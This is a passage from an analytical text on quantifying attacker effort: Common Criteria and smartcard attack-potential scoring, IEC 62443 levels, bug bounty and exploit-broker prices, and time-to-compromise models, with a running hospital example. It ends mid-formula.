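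Many cryptographic methods also have a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who could break the method could, with little extra work, solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, but people have tried to solve it and failed, and their failures are also evidence that the method is secure. No reduction covers the hospital, because an intruder with a doctor's password can get in without solving a hard problem. Statistical models of whole networks exist, but researchers fit them to data or to expert judgement, which is a much weaker basis than a reduction.

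Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that many protection mechanisms don't allow a direct work-factor calculation. One example is a server that checks a user's permissions before opening any file. If the program is correct, no amount of computing will get an outsider the file. If it contains a mistake, the attacker only needs to find it, and the work that takes can't be calculated by counting 2ⁿ possibilities.

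### Defences that create something to guess

Computational measures are reasonable where the defence itself is random. For example, Windows and Linux can place the parts of a program at random positions in memory. An exploit that has to jump to a particular position must then guess it, and the number of possible positions corresponds to the size of the key space. This is one form of *automated diversity*, in which software makes each copy of a program different.

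Suppose there are 2¹⁶ possible positions, a wrong guess crashes the program, and it restarts with the same layout. An attacker who makes 100 guesses per second needs five and a half minutes on average to find the right position. With 2²⁸ positions, the average is more than two weeks, which gives defenders plenty of time to notice the crashes. This measure assumes that the attacker can search every action efficiently, so nobody has to predict how creative the attacker will be.

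The calculation assumes that the attacker must guess every random bit and cannot find another flaw that reveals the layout. Many randomised defences have turned out much weaker than expected from their number of random bits. The defender can avoid relying on a secret layout by running two differently arranged copies of the program on the same input and raising an alarm if they behave differently. An exploit built for one arrangement should fail on the other, even if the attacker knows both. None of this helps against the fake login page, since both copies would accept the doctor's password.

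## Attack-potential points and attacker-defined levels in product standards

Attacking a smart card or payment terminal rarely takes a known number of guesses, so certifiers can't measure the difficulty in bits. Product standards use two substitutes. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, laboratories score each attack in points, much as safe testers score attacks in resistance units. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, describes four kinds of attacker and lists the controls a product needs against each.

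### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), calls the effort an attack needs its *attack potential*. The evaluator rates it by adding up points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
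| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

Elapsed time covers everything from looking for the flaw to carrying out the attack. *Restricted* knowledge is what the developer shares with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, and *critical* knowledge is what only a few individuals have. The window of opportunity is *easy* if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples of it, *moderate* if less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples are enough, and *difficult* beyond that. An attack doesn't count, whatever its score, if the attacker can't get enough access to carry it out, for instance because the attack takes two weeks and the owner changes a key every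 week.

An evaluator lists the possible attacks on the product in its intended environment, estimates a score for each, and tests those that remain in doubt after theoretical analysis. The lowest-scoring attack that works determines the result.

| Lowest score of a successful attack | Product resists attackers up to | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | None | None |
| 10–13 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
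| 14–19 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The developer chooses which AVA_VAN level to apply for. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require resistance to a Basic attacker. For AVA_VAN.1 the evaluator searches only public information for flaws, while AVA_VAN.2 also requires studying the design documents. Under EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.1 and 2 count as "substantial" assurance and AVA_VAN.3 to 5 as "high".

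Suppose the hospital carries patient records on an encrypted portable drive that erases itself after ten wrong PINs. An attacker buys eight drives of the same model and finds after three weeks that an electromagnetic pulse at the right moment stops the drive from counting wrong PINs. The attacker then takes a nurse's drive, tries every PIN in one afternoon, and puts the drive back.

| Factor | Evaluator's judgement | Points |
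|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks and an afternoon | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert in hardware attacks | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Manuals and data sheets from the internet | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | One afternoon with the nurse's drive, nine drives in all | 1 |
| Equipment | Pulse generator and positioning table, about €40,000 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **15** |

With 15 points, the drive can pass AVA_VAN.3 but not AVA_VAN.4, provided no other attack scores lower. A weakness in the encryption algorithm would not affect the rating, because Common Criteria excludes algorithms from this analysis. The manual also warns that flaws with high individual scores may together give a lower rating, since one flaw can make another easier to exploit.

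### Finding an attack and repeating it

The drive's 15 points combine three weeks of research with an afternoon's work. If the attacker publishes instructions, the next thief needs only the afternoon. The card industry wanted to know how much effort each stage takes, so evaluators score the two separately under the smartcard rules. *Identification* is developing the attack and showing that it works. *Exploitation* is repeating it on another card, and the evaluator assumes that a different person does this with a complete script from the first attacker.

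The EU version of these rules is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It follows the Joint Interpretation Library's 2024 document of the same title, which European certification bodies wrote with the card industry. The EU's certification group endorsed the ENISA version in March 2025, and it becomes binding when the European Commission adds it to the EUCC regulation. Its change log lists only clarifications and a new cross-reference since the version the Commission adopted in January 2024.

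If the pulse attack worked on a hospital staff card instead of a drive, the score would be:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient, with the script: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Under ten: 0 | Under ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
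| **Total** | **11** | **9** |

The evaluator adds the two columns to get 20. A smart card needs 16 points to resist Basic attackers, 21 for Enhanced-Basic, 25 for Moderate and 31 for High, so this card resists only Basic attackers. The drive was rated one class higher against the same attack because the two tables have different points and thresholds.

Because exploitation is scored separately, a product can lose many points if every unit holds the same secret. An attack that takes more than a month (5 points), experts in several fields (7) and bespoke equipment (5) scores 17 for identification. If each card has its own key, and repeating the attack takes most of a week (4), an expert (4) and the same equipment (6), exploitation adds 14. The total is 31, and the card resists High attackers. If all the cards contain the same master key, the attack script includes the key and ENISA's rules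 award no points for exploitation, so the total stays at 17, which is enough only for Basic. The developer therefore has a strong reason to give each card a different key.

The rules also account for how long a secret is worth having, as Shannon did. If a bank deactivates a lost card's keys within days, an attack that takes a week is not practical, but a key that works across the whole system might be worth a year's effort. When the evaluator needs a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, about as long as a generation of cards stays in use.

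Laboratories have much less time than that. ENISA expects AVA_VAN.5 testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, and an evaluator rarely spends more than three months attacking one product. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how long the full attack would take. To rate an attack at more than four months, the evaluator needs measurements, not just intuition, to support the extrapolation.

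A laboratory can also save time by asking the developer for *open samples*, cards on which testers can run their own software without the usual protections. The evaluator then calculates the score twice. The first calculation estimates the effort for an attacker without an open sample. The second uses the effort the laboratory actually spent, plus up to 9 points for how closely the developer guards the samples. The lower total normally counts. This lets the laboratory assess a longer attack with three months of testing, though the result depends on how well the evaluator estimates the effort the sample saved.

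### Thresholds for payment terminals

An attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat can still get a high total when the two scores are added. The rules for payment terminals therefore set a minimum for the exploitation score as well as for the total. The thresholds below are from version 6.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), the card industry's standard for these devices.

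| What the attacker achieves | Minimum total | Minimum for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts the keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Hides a bug in the keypad that records PINs | 26 | 13 |
| Works out a PIN from sound, power use or radio emissions | 26 | 13 |
| Tampers with the chip card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Alters the screen prompts so that customers enter a PIN unprotected | 18 | 9 |
| Reads magnetic-stripe or contactless card data | 16 | 8 |

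A keypad attack that scores 20 for identification and 6 for exploitation totals 26, but the terminal still fails. The thresholds also depend on what the attacker gets, presumably because a stolen key exposes more PINs than a bug in one keypad. Each threshold therefore has its own definition of success, as in the five-part requirement. The Council defines its points in its own test manual, so 26 points for a terminal need not equal 26 for a smart card. Version 7.0 followed in May 2025. Malone (2025) counts 59 changes to the requirements in *Just Published*, so some thresholds may have changed.

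### Adding up unlike factors

Common Criteria says its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also says the factors are not independent, since an attacker can often substitute expertise or equipment for time.

Adding points would make some sense if they were logarithms of cost, because a wage bill is time multiplied by a daily rate, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying. But the time points aren't logarithmic. Going from one month to two adds 3 points, while going from three months to six, also a doubling, adds 7. Equipment fits even less well, because its price adds to the wage bill instead of multiplying it.

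Here are two attacks that both score 15 and need only public knowledge and unlimited access:

- A layman works for five months with standard equipment (15 + 0 + 0). At $3,000 a month, this costs $15,000.
- An expert works for two weeks with a bespoke microscope (2 + 6 + 7). At $1,500 a day for ten working days, the labour also costs $15,000, but the microscope costs $300,000.

The expert's attack costs 21 times as much as the other for a criminal who has to buy the microscope. If the attacker is a state laboratory that already owns one, both attacks have the same marginal cost, and the expert's is ten times faster. No single set of points can therefore be right for both attackers. Gupta and Rana found the same problem with time and memory in cryptography.

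I think the sum is defensible as a rough ranking of attacks on one type of product, especially smart cards, where the same small community of laboratories and manufacturers keeps revising the table. It's a poor way to estimate cost or to compare a card with a firewall. A developer or buyer who knows which attackers matter can avoid the sum, because Common Criteria also allows a requirement to specify individual factors, such as expert skill and specialised equipment.

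Each score also depends on judgement. In the drive example, an evaluator who thought a merely proficient attacker could succeed would award 3 points for expertise instead of 6. The total would be 12, and the drive would fail AVA_VAN.3. Evaluators may also choose values between those in the table when a case falls near a boundary.

The manual's worked example has more than one plausible answer. In it, a terminal uses four-digit PINs, and users may not repeat a digit or choose a sequence such as 3456. That leaves 5,026 possible PINs, so an attacker making one guess a minute finds the right one in about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point, which is right if access is unlimited. But the text calls access "easy", which would make it 2 points, and the manual defines an attack that needs more than a day of access as "moderate", which would make it 5. The manual also describes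 a score of 1 as below Basic, although its table classes every score from 0 to 9 as Basic. The terminal fails with any score below 10, so these inconsistencies don't change the verdict, but the same disagreement near a threshold would change it.

There is little evidence on how often Common Criteria laboratories agree. The closest evidence concerns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several common types of flaw inconsistently. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68 percent gave different severity ratings to the same flaws. Smartcard evaluators probably do better, because they specialise in one kind of product and certification bodies can give them reference ratings. The developer can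 also challenge a score, and the certification body decides if the developer and the laboratory can't agree. That procedure produces one official score, but it doesn't measure how far apart the scores of two laboratories working separately would have been.

### Levels that describe an attacker

Common Criteria names motivation as part of attack potential but has no row for it in the table because, according to the manual, it is hard to derive probabilities or asset values from motivation. The four security levels (SL) of IEC 62443 do include it. Part 3-3 of the series, published in 2013, defines each level as protection against a kind of violation.

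| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

These definitions include no success probability and no figures for money, time or staff. SL 3 and SL 4 differ only in the attacker's resources and motivation, and one engineer could reasonably take "moderate resources" to mean $50,000 while another takes it to mean $5 million.

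The standard uses the same four levels for three purposes. The *target* level is the one the owner decides a part of the plant needs. The *capability* level is what a product can provide if the installer configures it correctly. The *achieved* level is what the installed system provides. Suppose the hospital sets a target of SL 3 for its ventilation controls and buys a controller with that capability. If the installer then gives all the technicians one shared account, the achieved level for logins is only SL 1.

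The owner can set a separate level for each of seven *foundational requirements*:

1. identification and authentication control (who is logging in)
2. use control (what they may do)
3. system integrity
4. data confidentiality
5. restricted data flow (how the network separates its parts)
6. timely response to events
7. resource availability

The hospital might want SL 3 for most of these but only SL 1 for data confidentiality, because ventilation readings need little secrecy. A low level is sensible if the hospital can tolerate the harm it allows. But it would be a mistake to set a low level for data flow merely because separating the network is expensive, since an attacker could use that weakness to reach everything else.

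### Why meeting the controls doesn't show that the attacker would fail

An assessor who certifies a product to SL 3 doesn't hire a moderately funded attacker with control-system skills. The assessor checks a list of controls. For human logins under part 3-3, the list builds up as follows:

- SL 1: the system identifies and authenticates users.
- SL 2: it does so for each user individually.
- SL 3: it also requires multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a hardware key, for access from untrusted networks.
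- SL 4: it requires multifactor authentication on every network.

Each of these controls makes some attacks harder, but the claim that the SL 3 list stops the SL 3 attacker is a committee's judgement, and certification doesn't test it. A product could have every control on the list and still have a programming error that lets an outsider skip the login page. Part 4-1 of the series, on how suppliers develop products, requires penetration testing, but it doesn't require the testers to have the budget, time or skills of the attacker at the claimed level. RAND's levels for AI developers have the same gap between the attackers that define the levels and the controls recommended for them.

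The argument for this approach is that assessors can audit controls but not attackers. Two assessors who look for multifactor authentication will usually agree on whether it's there, and an engineer whose system fails the audit knows what to fix. Hiring a team of attackers costs more, and two teams with the same budget may do better or worse than each other. Attacking a working chemical plant can also be dangerous. And a control such as separating the safety system from the office network blocks many attacks, including some that no team would have tried.

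This is a strong argument for using lists in individual audits, but a much weaker one for naming an attacker in the standard without ever checking that the list stops that attacker. A standards body could check this on a sample. For example, it could choose 20 systems certified at SL 2, build copies where attacking the originals would be unsafe, and pay teams with fixed budgets and generic skills to break in. If eight teams succeeded, the SL 2 list would clearly be inadequate. If none did, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, but owners would know far more than they do from the list alone.

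## Exploit prices and bug bounties as measures of attacker cost

Many software companies offer a *bug bounty*, a reward for anyone who reports a flaw in their products, and brokers pay far more for flaws that stay secret. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using such payments to measure how secure a product is. His measure, the *cost to break*, is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in the product. He hoped that a dollar figure would let customers tell a secure product from one merely advertised as secure.

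Suppose a company offers $20,000 for the first working exploit against a rival's product, and someone sells it one. A criminal could have bought the same exploit at that price, so the rival's product costs at most $20,000 to break. The company then offers $50,000 for every flaw in its own product and fixes each one until the reports stop. It can now claim that its product costs at least $50,000 to break.

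Paying $50,000 for every easy flaw would be expensive, so Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it. A tester who can find a flaw for $3,000 can't safely wait for the reward to reach $50,000, because another tester who can find it for $4,000 would claim the reward first.

The upper bound needs few assumptions, since somebody really did sell an exploit at that price. The lower bound is much harder to establish.

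### The argument for a lower bound

The argument runs as follows:

1. Many capable people know about a reward of X and can get hold of the product.
2. They search for a flaw if they expect to earn more than the search costs.
3. Anyone who finds a flaw would rather claim the reward than sell the flaw elsewhere or keep it.
4. The company reads every report, pays for every real flaw and repairs it.
5. Nobody claims the reward.
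6. So finding a flaw costs most potential sellers more than X.

The word "most" in the conclusion is a serious limitation, because the bound in a security requirement has to cover the most capable attacker within the stated limits. A government team that never sells what it finds might find a flaw for a tenth of X and leave the reward unclaimed.

The argument also assumes that everyone who finds a flaw gets paid. In practice, someone else may report it first, or the company may reject the report. If q is the chance that a real flaw earns the full reward, and C is the expected cost of finding one, then searching is worthwhile when qX is greater than C. An unclaimed reward therefore shows at most that

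C > qX.

With a reward of $100,000 and an even chance of payment, the lower bound is $50,000.

C also averages over failed searches. If a search costs $20,000 and succeeds one time in ten, each flaw costs $200,000 on average, so a $100,000 reward would not attract anyone motivated by money. But a criminal with only $20,000 could still pay for one search and have a 10 percent chance of success. In a 2004 reply to Schechter, Ozment treated the scheme as an auction and used auction theory to improve its design, though he also argued that the concept had fundamental problems.

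### What the buyer gets

A software company buys information that lets it fix a flaw. According to SecurityWeek, brokers typically resell exploits to government agencies or private organisations without telling the software's maker. Their customers need an exploit that works reliably and stays secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites estimates that governments and criminals pay about ten times what software companies pay, largely because they are buying a finished exploit instead of a description of a flaw.

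Phones and browsers have several layers of defence, so taking one over usually requires a *chain* of exploits. A *zero-click* chain needs no action from the victim, while a *one-click* chain needs the victim to do something, such as open a link. An exploit with *persistence* keeps control of the device after a restart. The broker Crowdfense prices partial chains proportionally, according to Security Affairs, and Apple pays less for components that researchers can't link together.

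Exclusivity also raises the price, because every extra user makes it more likely that somebody will notice the exploit. *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (Positive Technologies, 2026) records an anonymous seller advertising a claimed iPhone exploit chain in April 2026, at $17,000 for an exclusive sale or $900 to $3,000 for a non-exclusive copy. The advertisement is not evidence that the exploit works, and a price so far below the brokers' offers is a reason to doubt that it does.

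### Offers and confirmed payments

The table shows maximum offers. Apple announced its figures in October 2025. Google changed its Android and Chrome rewards in April 2026, and the amounts come from TechRadar and SecurityWeek. SC Magazine and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported Crowdfense's 2024 list.

| Buyer | Target | Maximum offer |
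|---|---|---|
| Apple | Zero-click chain | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |
| Apple | One-click chain | $1 million |
| Apple | Attack by radio from nearby | $1 million |
| Apple | Locked device in the attacker's hands | $500,000 |
| Google | Zero-click chain against the Pixel phone's Titan M2 security chip | $1.5 million with persistence, $750,000 without |
| Google | Full Chrome chain | $250,000, doubled for defeating a memory protection called MiraclePtr |
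| Crowdfense | Zero-click phone chain sent by text message | $9 million |
| Crowdfense | iPhone | $5–7 million |
| Crowdfense | Android | $5 million |
| Crowdfense | iMessage or WhatsApp | $3–5 million |
| Crowdfense | Safari | $3.5 million |
| Crowdfense | Chrome | $3 million |

Some offers have risen quickly. Google's top Android reward was previously $1 million, according to HotHardware, and Crowdfense's 2019 list stopped at $3 million.

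Confirmed payments are much smaller. Apple says it has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each, and that several reports earned $500,000. Google paid a record total of $17.1 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

Private sales rarely become public. The best-known case is the FBI's reported payment of about $1 million in 2016 for a way to unlock an iPhone. Ablon and Bogart wrote in 2017, citing people in the trade, that most exploits sold to government buyers went for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Public price lists can be too high or too low. Ablon and Bogart also heard that sellers often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them, but one firm said its prices were three to five times those on the public list of Zerodium, another broker. SecurityWeek reported that the head of Operation Zero,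 a broker that offered $20 million in 2023, also said his rivals were probably paying more than their outdated lists showed.

The table also gives reason to doubt the third premise. Crowdfense's offer for Chrome is six to twelve times Google's. Part of the difference pays for reliability and secrecy, but someone who cared only about money would still have a strong reason to sell to the broker. Schechter assumed that the software company would outbid criminals. Google still gets plenty of reports, presumably because many researchers want the flaw fixed, or don't want to help spies or risk breaking the law. Sellers' choices therefore depend on more than the price.

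### What an unclaimed reward shows

Nobody had claimed two of Apple's rewards when it announced the increases. Apple now offers $100,000 for completely bypassing Gatekeeper, the Mac's defence against malicious software, without any action by the user, a reward that had been in the programme since 2020. It offers $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts. Both offers are much like Schechter's rising reward.

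If the Gatekeeper reward stayed unclaimed at $100,000, that would be some evidence that most outside researchers can't find a bypass cheaply. But nobody knows how hard they have tried. A red team that fails can report how many hours it spent, whereas a bounty programme doesn't record the hours of people who gave up. After five years without a valid report, the number of researchers who looked could be ten or a thousand.

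A researcher who finds a flaw may not be able to report it. Bynario, an Italian startup, found a macOS flaw that could give an attacker full control of a machine, but could not report it to Apple because of a limit on open reports. Its chief executive put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Apple has since contacted Bynario. Legal threats can also prevent reporting, as they did with the researchers who found flaws in electronic safe locks.

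Prices also depend on demand. Ablon and Bogart think strong demand probably drove up what the FBI paid. By contrast, a flaw in a records program used by 40 hospitals might take a competent researcher a week to find, yet no broker may want it. A low price would then reflect the lack of buyers rather than how hard the program is to break. A sole buyer can also pay less than the work cost, at least until researchers stop looking.

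### A private stockpile, 2002 to 2016

Attackers normally hide their exploit stockpiles, but Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits held by a group they code-named BUSBY. The data end in March 2016, before AI tools could do much of the work of developing exploits.

After finding a flaw, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, with a range of 1 to 955 days. Finding the flaw took about a month on average, according to developers interviewed for the study. Assuming a salary of $150,000, overheads of 40 percent and 261 working days a year, the labour cost of one exploit was

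($150,000 × 1.4 ÷ 261) × (21.45 + 15.73 working days) ≈ $29,915.

A month-long search costs about $21,000 in labour, well below an exploit's usual sale price of $50,000 to $100,000. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price to scarcity and to the exploit's value to the buyer, but their calculation leaves out searches that find nothing. If only one month-long search in three succeeded, labour would cost about $64,000 per exploit, within the usual price range. Much of the apparent profit could therefore be pay for failed searches.

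Using 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw survived an average of 6.9 years (95 percent confidence interval: 5.4 to 8.8 years) before an outsider found and disclosed it. A quarter survived less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the average relies on extrapolation.

In a typical year, BUSBY lost 5.76 percent of its stockpile, or about one exploit in 17, because outsiders found and disclosed the flaws. The survival data give a higher rate of about one in five, with 26 of the 127 flaws becoming public within a year of BUSBY finding them. The rates differ partly because the stockpile figure also counts flaws in abandoned products, which nobody was going to fix, and flaws whose status was uncertain.

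Either rate is a problem for Schechter's lower bound. A company can fix every vulnerability that outsiders report, until the reports stop, while an attacker still holds several working exploits. The company's claim about attacker cost would then be true for people who search for new vulnerabilities to sell to it, but false for the attacker who already has exploits.

### Pricing an intrusion at the hospital

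Suppose an outsider wants to copy the hospital's patient records using only zero-days. The outsider takes over an administrator's browser, gains full control of the administrator's Mac, and then breaks into the records server.

| Exploit | Price | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome chain | $3 million | Crowdfense's 2024 offer |
| Full control of the Mac | $100,000–200,000 | Bynario's valuation of its own flaw |
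| Records server | $50,000–100,000 | Usual sale prices in 2017 |
| **Total** | **$3.15–3.3 million** | |

The total mixes an offer, a seller's own estimate and a nine-year-old price range. Broker lists also show what the finder receives, and a customer would have to pay the broker's margin as well. Other costs are missing altogether:

- **Access.** Somebody has to identify the administrator and get them to visit the attacker's web page.
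- **Operators.** Three people working for six months at the RAND study's labour rate would cost $315,000.
- **Infrastructure.** The team needs rented servers and probably a copy of the records program to practise on.
- **Exposure.** If the hospital captures the Chrome chain and Google fixes the flaw, the attacker can't use the chain against anyone else. A 10 percent chance of losing $3 million of future use is worth $300,000.

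The prices also don't account for the chance that an exploit fails. If each exploit works 80 percent of the time, all three work in only 51 percent of attempts.

An attacker who already owned all three exploits would count the $315,000 for operators and the $300,000 for exposure, plus access and infrastructure, but not the purchase price. This is one reason a state's marginal cost can be far below the market price.

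None of these totals is the hospital's work factor, because the fake login page in the earlier example cost only $2,000. Ablon and Bogart also note that many attacks, and perhaps most, use flaws that are already public. The price of a Chrome chain is still useful to the hospital, because its $200,000 attacker almost certainly couldn't buy one at Crowdfense's price, which makes that path unlikely but doesn't rule out the others.

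### AI-assisted flaw discovery in 2026

AI tools have made it much cheaper to find some flaws. The seven people at Bynario reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 they used ChatGPT and found more than 50 in three weeks, according to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. Comparing exploits reported in 2025 with exploits found in 2026 overstates the increase, but it is still large.

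Defenders have the same tools. Sims also reports that two consecutive versions of Chrome fixed more than 1,000 flaws, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Google says one of its models found serious flaws in Google's services within two hours and wrote a fully reliable exploit, but The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) notes that nobody outside Google has verified this.

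Bounty programmes have struggled to handle the reports they receive. The founder of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that more than 15 percent of reports used to describe real flaws, but fewer than 5 percent did in 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. He ended the bounty in January 2026. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty in March, and the database maker Turso closed its programme in May, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* The number of reports kept growing. HackerOne received 22 percent more in the third quarter than in the second, and submissions to the cryptocurrency platform Immunefi rose 136 percent in a year, according to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*.

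Rewards have moved in both directions. In July GitHub cut its public reward for a critical flaw from at least $20,000 to $10,000, while offering $30,000 or more to an invited group of researchers. Google phased out some Chrome bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions, but raised its top Android reward and said it was favouring flaws that are hard to detect with automated tools. OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges more than fourfold on average, and its largest possible payout is now $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

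The changes in GitHub's and OpenAI's rewards partly reflect the cost of checking reports, which has little to do with the cost of finding a flaw. GitHub said it wanted to reduce noise, and The Hacker News notes that GitHub pays established researchers at higher rates. The changes therefore don't show that GitHub became half as hard to break into in July, or OpenAI four times as hard. When companies limit submissions or take longer to read them, q also falls, so an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence than it was a few years ago.

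Attackers' costs could rise or fall as a result. Flaws are cheaper to find, but companies are also fixing them faster, and the ones that remain may be harder to find. Crowdfense's 2024 list is too old to show which effect is larger. If defenders keep fixing flaws at the rate of the recent Chrome releases, secret exploits will probably stop working much sooner than BUSBY's did, and attackers will have to replace them more often.

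## Models of time-to-compromise and attack surface

Exploits have prices only where somebody wants to buy them. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate an attacker's effort without relying on a market, using a description of the system's machines, their known flaws and who can reach them. If this worked, the hospital could estimate the effort needed to compromise its records server without hiring anyone to attack it, and could recalculate the estimate after every change.

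### Effort in place of operating time

Engineers describe a pump's reliability as the probability that it runs for a given number of hours without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether security could have a similar measure. They replaced hours of operation with the attacker's effort, since a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort includes money, elapsed time, skill and work done elsewhere, such as practising on another copy of the system. Some of this effort takes no time. For example, an attacker can raise the chance of success by offering a larger bribe.

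If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the *security function* is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system survives an attack of effort e. The success curve is therefore 1 − R(e). Its *hazard rate* is the chance of success per extra unit of effort, given that everything so far has failed.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which makes E exponentially distributed:

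R(e) = exp(−λe),

where 1/λ is the average effort per breach. Reliability engineers often use this formula, and it would be very convenient here because a single number would fix the whole success curve. But Systems X and Y from the first section show what can go wrong. Both give an attacker with $1 million an even chance. An exponential curve through that point gives an attacker with $200,000 a 13 percent chance, whereas the true figures were 20 percent for X and 1 percent for Y.

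Littlewood and colleagues themselves doubted the exponential model. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard rate should fall as the good ideas run out. But attackers also learn from their failures, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel, but nobody had the data to tell. The probability of compromise might also level off below 100 percent if some systems would survive even unlimited spending.

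Time-to-compromise is harder to model when there are several attackers. If their successes are independent and purely random, only their total effort matters, so a hundred people who each try for ten hours are as dangerous as one who tries for 1,000. This doesn't hold for a flaw that takes 200 hours of continuous study to find, because all hundred would stop too early. It also doesn't hold if all hundred try the same few tricks.

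Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those have enough breaches to study. This seriously limits the approach's use at well-defended companies, since better defences leave fewer breaches to fit a curve to.

### Students as attackers

One of their suggestions was to have "tame" attackers attack a real system and to record what they did. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, by Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden carried out with Littlewood and Brocklehurst. Jonsson and Olovsson's *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996) describes a fuller experiment, in which they invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded the students' activities continuously.

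Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, divided an attack into three phases:

1. In the *learning phase*, attackers are still finding out how to attack the system. Breaches are rare and mostly a matter of luck.
2. In the *standard attack phase*, they use known methods and succeed much more often.
3. In the *innovative attack phase*, they have used up the known methods and have to invent new ones, so breaches become rare again.

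In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution. If the average is ten hours, a student has a 10 percent chance of a breach in the first hour, 63 percent within ten hours and 90 percent within 23. A student who has spent ten hours without a breach has the same chance of one in the next hour as a student who is just starting.

This was evidence for a constant hazard rate, but only in the standard phase of an attack. Jonsson and Olovsson also developed the three phases from this experiment and similar ones, so the same data couldn't test them independently. The standard phase may be the least relevant to a well-defended system. If a hospital fixes every known flaw, attackers have to move to the innovative phase almost at once. The experiment produced few breaches in that phase, and the exponential result doesn't apply to it.

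### McQueen's time-to-compromise formula

The students' times applied to one system. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, wanted a formula that would give the expected time for any machine from its known flaws and the attacker's skill. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States and were mainly interested in industrial control systems. Their formula combines three ways for an attacker to get in:

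T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃(1 − P₁)u

- **An exploit is ready.** P₁ is the probability that the attacker already has an exploit for at least one of the machine's V known flaws. It equals 1 − exp(−VM/K), where M is the number of exploits the attacker has and K is the number of known flaws in all products. The attack then takes t₁ = 1 day.
- **The attacker has to write an exploit for a known flaw.** Each attempt takes 5.8 days, the average time at that date between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of an exploit. If the attacker is skilled enough to exploit A of the V flaws and tries them in random order, the expected number of attempts is (V + 1)/(A + 1). So t₂ = 5.8(V + 1)/(A + 1).
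- **None of the known flaws is usable.** The probability of this is u = (1 − A/V)^V. The attacker has to wait for a new flaw or find one, which takes t₃ = 30.42(V/A − 0.5) + 5.8 days. The 30.42 days are a twelfth of a year, so the formula assumes about one new flaw a month.

Skill enters through M and A, which McQueen and colleagues set for four levels of attacker from novice to expert. For a worked case, suppose that the hospital's attacker has exploits for 2 percent of all known flaws and can write one for half of the flaws on any machine. With ten known flaws on the records server,

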